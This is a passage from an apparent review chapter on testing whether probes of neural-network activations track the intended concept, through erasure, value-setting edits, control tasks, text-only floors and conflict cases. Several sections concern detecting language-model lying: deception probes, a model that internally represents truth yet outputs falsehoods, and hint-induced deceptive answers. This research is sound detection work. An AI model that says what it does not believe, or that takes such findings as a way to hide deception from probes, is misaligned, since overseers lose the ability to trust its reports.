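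*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a null result from deleting a truth probe's direction in the language model Minerva-7B. The probe distinguished true from false premises with 77% accuracy. The deletion was tested on 25 prompts where the model represents the right answer but outputs a wrong one. It restored the right answer on none of them and changed the output on only 3, as many as deleting the direction of an unrelated word. Deleting the direction of the wrong answer's own token restored the right answer on 11.

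The paper concludes that the probe found a real representation that does not help sustain the falsehood. The 11 successes show that an edit of this kind can change these outputs. But deleting one probe direction can leave truth readable along others, so the result is stronger evidence about that direction than about the concept of truth. With 25 prompts, the result is also compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%.

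### Setting a concept to another value

A researcher can change a concept's value instead of removing it, and check whether the output changes in the predicted way. Random damage might make a model worse, but is unlikely to raise errors for one value and lower them for the other.

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, built a method called AlterRep on this idea. It uses the directions that INLP finds. For a single direction w of length 1, let h₀ be the activation h with its component along w removed. The two edited versions are

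h⁺ = h₀ + α|w·h| w and h⁻ = h₀ − α|w·h| w,

so that a classifier with direction w puts the first on the positive side and the second on the negative side, whatever the original value. The number α sets the strength. Ravfogel and colleagues used eight directions and α = 4.

Ravfogel et al. (2021) tested whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" lies outside the clause "the officers love", so it agrees with "skater" and not "officers". If BERT uses the boundary, an edit that marks the verb as inside the clause should make "are" more likely, and one that marks it as outside should make "is" more likely. All layers contained information about the boundaries, but BERT used it as English grammar predicts only in the middle layers.

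The training sentences were designed to prevent aliasing. All the verbs were in the past tense, where English rarely marks singular and plural, so the directions were unlikely to encode number. The same words appeared inside and outside clauses. Without these precautions, an edit meant to move the boundary could have changed the number directly and produced the predicted errors.

Setting a concept's value does not avoid the problem with the labels, because they still determine the direction w. In the example with belief-based labels, INLP's first classifier uses only the belief coordinate. Setting that coordinate to "false" and then to "true" makes a network that answers by belief output "no" and then "yes", as predicted for a network that uses truth. The same edits do not affect a network that answers by truth. If w is instead the difference of class means, (0.6, 1), the edit changes both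 coordinates. With α = 1, setting a true and believed statement to "false" moves it from (1, 1) to about (−0.41, −1.35), and either network switches to "no". Getting the predicted answer under both settings is good evidence against general damage, but it does not show whether the network uses truth or belief.

Marks and Tegmark added a direction for likely text to LLaMA-2's activations, which changed its answers about as much as adding a truth direction did. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) connects erasing a concept with changing its value by deriving both edits from the same function, so an error in the labels would affect both.

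The choice of labels may also explain why the general truth direction of Ying and colleagues slightly reduced a model's preference for correct answers, while most directions from single domains increased it. The labels for the general direction included sycophantic lies, and the direction for those lies alone reduced the preference even more. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes truth with sycophantic lying. The result could instead mean that the model represents truth in general but does not use that representation. The effects are also small, and mostly on the model's confidence rather than its answers.

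### How reliable the edits are

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared removal and setting on a task where BERT had to choose between "lock" and "locks" in sentences like "The boy with the keys … the door". The right answer depends only on the number of the subject, "boy", but the number of the nearer noun, "keys", could also affect BERT's choice.

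Canby and colleagues used separate *validation probes* to measure the effect of each edit to the subject's number. *Completeness* measures how close the probe's output for the subject comes to the target. The target is certainty about the new value when the edit sets a property, and an even split when it removes one. *Selectivity* measures how little the output for the other noun changes. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS / (C + S), which is high only if both are high. The table gives results for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

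| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Sets, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Sets, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Sets, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Sets, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

The nonlinear methods search for a small change to the activation that makes a neural network probe misclassify it. Their low selectivity fits a warning in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) that more powerful edits may also do more collateral damage, which makes a change in behaviour harder to attribute to the concept. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, but no method was reliable in every layer. More reliable edits generally changed BERT's behaviour more. AlterRep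 made BERT choose the wrong verb almost every time at most of the strengths tested.

Canby and colleagues conclude that removal may not be an effective way to test what a model uses, but the scores make removal look worse than it is. A validation probe is trained on ordinary activations, and in English sentences the subject is always singular or plural. If the probe outputs "90% plural" for every erased activation, it is getting no information about the subject from them, yet the completeness score is only 0.2. The effects on behaviour are not directly comparable either, because perfect removal should reduce accuracy on a choice between two verbs to 50%, the level of guessing, while a perfect change of value should reduce it to 0%.

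Canby and colleagues trained the validation probes on a subset of sentences in which the grammatical numbers of the two nouns were unrelated. Otherwise, a probe for one noun's number might have relied partly on the other's, making the measurement of selectivity misleading. The equivalent for truth and belief would be to select, from the 1,000 statements, 100 for each of the four combinations of the two properties. This requires correct labels for both. With belief-based labels alone, the validation probe would measure belief, and an edit that changed only belief would be scored as completely successful at changing truth.

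Edits can also produce activations that never occur naturally. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give the example of a class whose activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another can give a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They also found such activations with three common methods, including one that shifts activations along a difference of means.

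Some departures from natural activations are harmless because they do not affect the later layers. Others activate pathways that the network does not normally use, which may happen to produce the behaviour the researcher predicted. In the example, all the erased statements have unnatural activations, since the belief coordinate is always 1 or −1 before erasure and 0 afterwards. The network's training does not determine what it should output at 0. Grant and colleagues reduced the departures in one method, without losing accuracy, by adding a training penalty that keeps edited activations close to natural ones. This makes it less likely that an effect comes from an unnatural activation, but a direction that moves statements from "believed" to "disbelieved" can keep the penalty as low as one that moves them from true to false.

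## Tests that show what a probe measures

Suppose a probe agrees with the labels on 97% of test cases, and 5% of the labels are wrong. Its accuracy about the concept could be anything from 92% to 98% overall, and from 0% to 60% on the mislabelled cases. Researchers can therefore learn little from ordinary test accuracy about how a probe handles conflict cases, and they need other tests.

### Bounds on accuracy

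Let *a* be the share of cases where the probe agrees with the label, and *d* the share of wrong labels. For a binary concept, a probe that disagrees with a wrong label is right. Let *m* be the share of all cases where this happens. The probe copies the remaining wrong labels, a share of *d* − *m*, so it agrees with correct labels on *a* − *d* + *m* of the cases. Adding the two ways of being right gives

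accuracy = (a − d + m) + m = a − d + 2m.

The share *m* cannot exceed *d* or the total disagreement, 1 − *a*, and it can be zero as long as *a* is at least *d*. Hence

a − d ≤ accuracy ≤ a − d + 2·min(d, 1 − a).

Here are the two extremes for 1,000 test cases with 50 wrong labels:

| | Right on the 950 correctly labelled cases | Right on the 50 mislabelled cases | Agreement with labels | Accuracy |
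|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 920 | 0 | 97% | 92% |
| Highest | 950 | 30 | 97% | 98% |

If 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, a perfect probe would agree with only 95% of the labels. A probe that agrees with 97% must have copied at least 20 of the errors. One that agrees with 95% could be perfect, or it could be wrong about 10% of the cases.

Rechecking only the cases where the probe and the label disagree can overstate the probe's accuracy, because it misses the label errors that the probe copied. Suppose the two disagree in 30 of 1,000 cases, and a recheck finds that the label was wrong in 20 of them. Correcting those labels raises the measured accuracy from 97% to 99%. If the probe also copied 30 label errors in the other 970 cases, its true accuracy is 96%.

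In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, a second language model relabelled 1,065 test items and agreed with the original labels on 96.5% of them. Counting a prediction as right if it matched either label raised a classifier's accuracy from 86.9% to 88.0%. Accepting either label cannot lower the score, and it cannot detect errors that both labellers make. A researcher also has to recheck a random sample of the cases where the probe and label agree. If a sample of 300 contains no wrong labels, the error rate among all such cases is probably below 1%.

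### Control tasks with random labels

A probe can also score well by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this with random labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict 45 part-of-speech tags from the representations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

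| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger network is almost as accurate on meaningless ones. Its accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest this may be because individual words are easier to identify in the first layer.

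The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection after getting conflicting results. Its method, which reads out properties by prompting the model, scored 74% on random tags. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

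Truth datasets need a different control, because each statement usually occurs only once and no probe could predict a random label for a new one. A researcher could instead assign random labels to something that recurs, such as countries, and label every statement about France "true" and every statement about Peru "false". This would show how much a probe could gain by memorising countries.

Random labels can't show whether a probe follows a different concept, though. In the example of the 1,000 statements, where the labels follow human belief, suppose every probe scores 50% on the control. Selectivity is then 50 points for a probe that follows belief and 30 for one that follows truth, so a researcher who wanted the truth probe but chose by selectivity would pick the one that follows belief.

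A control can also test whether a probe relies on a particular correlate of the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position. As a control, the paper shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which preserved the link between position and success. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other.

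The equivalent for truth would be to shuffle the labels among statements that people believe, and separately among those they disbelieve. If the labels only record belief, the shuffle changes none of them, so the selectivity is zero and the researcher can detect the problem. But this test requires a separate record of what people believe.

### Text-only floors

A probe may only be picking up cues in the wording. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tests how well the wording alone predicts the labels by training classifiers on counts of short sequences of words and characters. Their accuracy is the *floor* that a probe has to beat before its score is evidence of anything beyond the wording.

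For most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, the floor is close to chance when the training and test statements come from the same dataset. It is 46% for the plain city sentences and 62% for CommonClaim. But it is 99% for sentences like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", because the number words and their order reveal the answer, so a high score within that dataset shows little about the language model.

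Garg also trained text classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another, to compare them with Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probes on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 models.

| Training data | Test data | Text only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Plain and negated cities | Negated Spanish translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
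| Plain cities | Negated cities | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The first two rows are good evidence for the probes, because the wording of the training statements doesn't help with the test statements at all. Garg expresses this as the share of the available room that the probe uses,

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

with the ceiling set to 1. For the first row this is 94%.

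In the last two rows the floor is below chance, because the cues reverse. Replacing "larger" with "smaller" turns every true comparison into a false one, so a classifier that learned the order of the numbers gets everything wrong. The negated city sentences repeat the pairs from the plain ones with the labels flipped, and the text classifier had memorised some of those pairs. Garg does not use the formula in such cases. A probe's below-chance score after transfer need not reflect how a model represents truth, because a classifier with no access to a language model can also score below chance.

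Text-only baselines can also undermine a published claim. An earlier study read users' age, gender, education and social status from Llama-2-Chat's activations with 94–98% accuracy, but text classifiers reached 92–98% on the same conversations, in which language models played users with those attributes. Garg points out that this does not rule out that the model represents its users, since the conversations were designed to make the attributes readable from the text.

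Researchers can make the test harder by choosing examples with misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such queries to test probes that predict which capabilities a request requires. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the targeted property for 79% of the queries, compared with about 62% for two strong text-based classifiers.

A text-only floor can't rule out correlates that require knowledge. A classifier can't tell from word counts that people think camels store water in their humps, so a probe for human belief could beat the floor as easily as a probe for truth could. A more capable text classifier would raise the floor, but if it had learned facts and misconceptions, the floor would no longer measure only surface cues.

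### Changing the probe dataset

If a probe detects the intended concept, retraining it on different examples of that concept should give a similar direction. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested this on an image classifier that recognises places. They trained probes for 32 visual concepts on two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. The probes did well within their own collections, with average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, and the similarity for "rock" was slightly negative.

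Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections are responsible. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. The choice of collection also changed the explanations built from the labels. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different descriptions, such as "pool table" from one collection and "horse" from the other.

Language-model probes can depend just as much on their training data. According to Jayabahu, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compared about 2,000 deception probes with the test data held fixed, and attributed 70.6% of the variance in their AUROC to the pair of instructions used to fit each one.

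Running each probe on the other's dataset and comparing the scores is a better test of whether two probes measure different things than the cosine similarity between their directions. Ying and colleagues showed for truth probes that two directions can differ greatly and still score the examples in almost the same way. Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the probes measure the intended concept, because if the annotators of both datasets share a misconception, probes trained on either can learn it.

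### Measures of concept alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed in *Probing the Probes* that a probe trained only on a concept's correlates can still detect the concept. They trained ordinary probes for 148 kinds of object on activations from the image classifier ResNet-50. For each object, such as a horse, they collected images without it that the probe had classified as containing it. They then trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from other images without the object. The second probes were trained without any images of their target object, but they detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The directions of the two probes for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

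They propose three kinds of measure to supplement accuracy:

- *Hard accuracy* is accuracy after replacing the background of each test image with a random one. A probe that relies on grass to detect horses should do worse.
- The *segmentation score* is the share of the positive evidence for a concept that comes from inside the object's outline.
- *Augmentation robustness* measures how little the probe responds to changes that leave the concept intact, such as flipping the image or removing its colour.

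For a probe with unit direction *v*, the last measure is

R = 1 − average of |v·Δz| / ‖Δz‖,

where Δz is the change in the activation.

Hard accuracy gave the clearest result. Ordinary logistic regression probes fell from 83% on normal images to 55% on artificial ones, where guessing would give 50%. Probes trained to match the outline of the object fell only from 63% to 59%. Part of the drop could come from the artificial images, since a horse pasted onto a random background may be harder for the network to recognise. Training a probe on such images would show how high the score could go.

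Augmentation robustness is harder to interpret. All the probes scored above 0.9, but a random direction in a high-dimensional space would also score close to 1, because it is nearly perpendicular to almost any change. A high score alone therefore means little, though the measure is useful for comparing probes that are already accurate.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that the difference of means worked well with few examples but did not improve with more. If 99 of 100 horse photos contain grass, the one without grass hardly moves the average, whereas logistic regression can adjust its boundary to fit that photo. So although the difference of means best resists random label errors, it may learn little from rare conflict cases in its training data.

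Researchers can translate or reword statements and check whether the probe's score changes. This would expose a probe that depends on a particular phrase, but not one that follows popular belief, because a misconception stays popular when reworded.

### A procedure for conflict cases

The table shows how these tests apply to the 1,000 statements with belief-based labels, assuming that the wording contains no clues to the labels and that a probe cannot learn random labels.

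| Test | Probe that follows truth | Probe that follows belief |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the labels | 80% | 100% |
| Margin over random labels | 30 points | 50 points |
| Margin over the text-only floor | 30 points | 50 points |
| Change in score after rewording | None | None |
| Accuracy about truth on the 200 conflict cases | 100% | 0% |

Only the last row favours the right probe. Testing conflict cases takes five steps:

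1. Name the rival concepts that the probe might be following.
2. Collect examples where the rivals give different answers.
3. Relabel these examples for each rival, using stronger evidence than the original labels.
4. Freeze the probe.
5. Report the results for each combination of the rivals separately.

The annotators' instructions and the probe's own false positives are good places to look for rivals. The list will never be complete. Von Klinski and colleagues, for example, tested three rivals and still could not explain every failure.

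Some datasets contain very few conflict cases. Deception datasets often use the label "the instruction was deceptive" for the concept "the model lied". If the model lies at a rate *h* under honest instructions and *k* under deceptive ones, and both instructions are equally common, Jayabahu calculates that the label and the concept agree on a share

½[(1 − h) + k]

of the examples. With *h* = 2% and *k* = 94%, this is 96%, so 1,000 examples contain about 40 conflict cases. A researcher will usually have to search for more or write them. The search should use the rival concepts and not the probe's output, because selecting cases where the probe disagrees with the label would leave out the errors it copied.

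Whoever relabels the examples should not see the original labels or the probe's scores. They could use an encyclopedia to label truth and a survey to label belief.

Freezing a probe means fixing its layer, token position and direction before scoring the conflict cases, because a researcher who picks the layer that scores best on those cases has used them for training. A cut-off may not suit a new text format even if the direction still works. Sturgeon and colleagues applied a truth probe fitted on plain text to statements in a chat format, and it ranked them almost as well as a probe fitted on that format. But the format shifted all the scores by a constant, so the old cut-off would have misclassified some statements. The researchers therefore reported differences between scores instead of absolute values.

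Separate reporting matters even when every test label is correct. Suppose the activations are (T, B), with truth and belief equally strong, and the difference of means fitted to the belief-based labels gives each statement the score 1.2T + 2B. Over all 1,000 statements, this probe has an AUROC of 0.96 for truth, which looks excellent. The comparisons between groups show a different picture:

| Comparison | AUROC for the group named first |
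|---|---|
| True against false, both believed | 1 |
| True against false, both disbelieved | 1 |
| Believed against disbelieved, both true | 1 |
| True but disbelieved against false but believed | 0 |

The first two rows show that the score responds to truth when belief stays fixed. The third row shows that it also responds to belief when truth stays fixed. Only the last row shows which has the greater effect on the score when the two conflict. The overall AUROC does not reveal this because truth and belief conflict in only 4% of the pairs of true and false statements. Lu's comparison of correctness with self-judgement uses the same layout.

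Small groups make the results uncertain. If a probe is right on 30 of 50 conflict cases, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 46% to 72%, which includes chance accuracy.

### When nobody can label the conflict cases

The most important conflict cases are the ones where people are wrong and don't know it. If everybody holds a misconception, including the person who checks the labels, nobody can collect examples of it. Researchers can use three kinds of substitute, but each tests something slightly different from the original question.

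*Planted errors.* A researcher can take statements known to be true or false, mislabel some of them according to a rule, and see whether the probe learns the rule. OpenAI ran an experiment of this kind in which it mislabelled the longest examples. Gradually increasing the number of planted errors would show how many it takes for the probe to learn the rule. The rule should depend on something the network represents, since random label errors affect the probe much less. But an invented rule may be more or less salient to the model than a real misconception, and passing the test with one rule is little evidence about others.

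Researchers can also put the error in the model or its prompt, as with the quirky models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) asks a model a multiple-choice question ten times and keeps the question only if the model always picks the same letter. It then adds a hint to the prompt that pushes the model towards a different letter, and counts the new answer as deceptive. The label comes from the model's earlier answers, so it is available even for questions that no person can answer. This assumes that the hint changed only what the model said and not what it believed.

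*Questions resolved later.* When confident expert opinion turned out to be wrong, a statement can get one label from the old opinion and a different one from the later finding. The outdated beliefs that Sturgeon and colleagues tested provide such cases, although today's models were trained on text that includes the corrections. They warn that these beliefs are plausible-sounding falsehoods, unlike the plain factual statements used to train the probe, so the probe may respond to some other property of them.

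A stricter test would use questions settled after the model's training data ends, but only those whose answers the model could have inferred from that data. If the winner of an election couldn't have been inferred, a probe's failure to predict the winner wouldn't show a flaw in the probe. The useful cases are those where the evidence was already available and people had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. These are likely to be rare, and they are also a biased sample, because questions that get settled tend to be easier than those that stay open.

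Some answers can be checked formally even when people can't easily find or follow them. Multiplying two numbers is enough to confirm a factorisation, and a proof checker can verify each step of a proof that no person has followed. Researchers can therefore label answers that people could not judge unaided. To get conflict cases, a researcher could ask people to judge solutions by reading them, then select the wrong solutions that convinced them and the right ones that did not. Training a probe on the human judgements would reward it for tracking persuasiveness, and comparing its outputs with the checker's results on these cases would show whether it did.

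Formal checks cover mainly mathematics and programs, and truth probes do not always transfer between subjects, as with Lu's correctness directions. A checker also certifies only the formal statement it receives, so a human still has to label whether that statement means the same as the sentence the probe scored.
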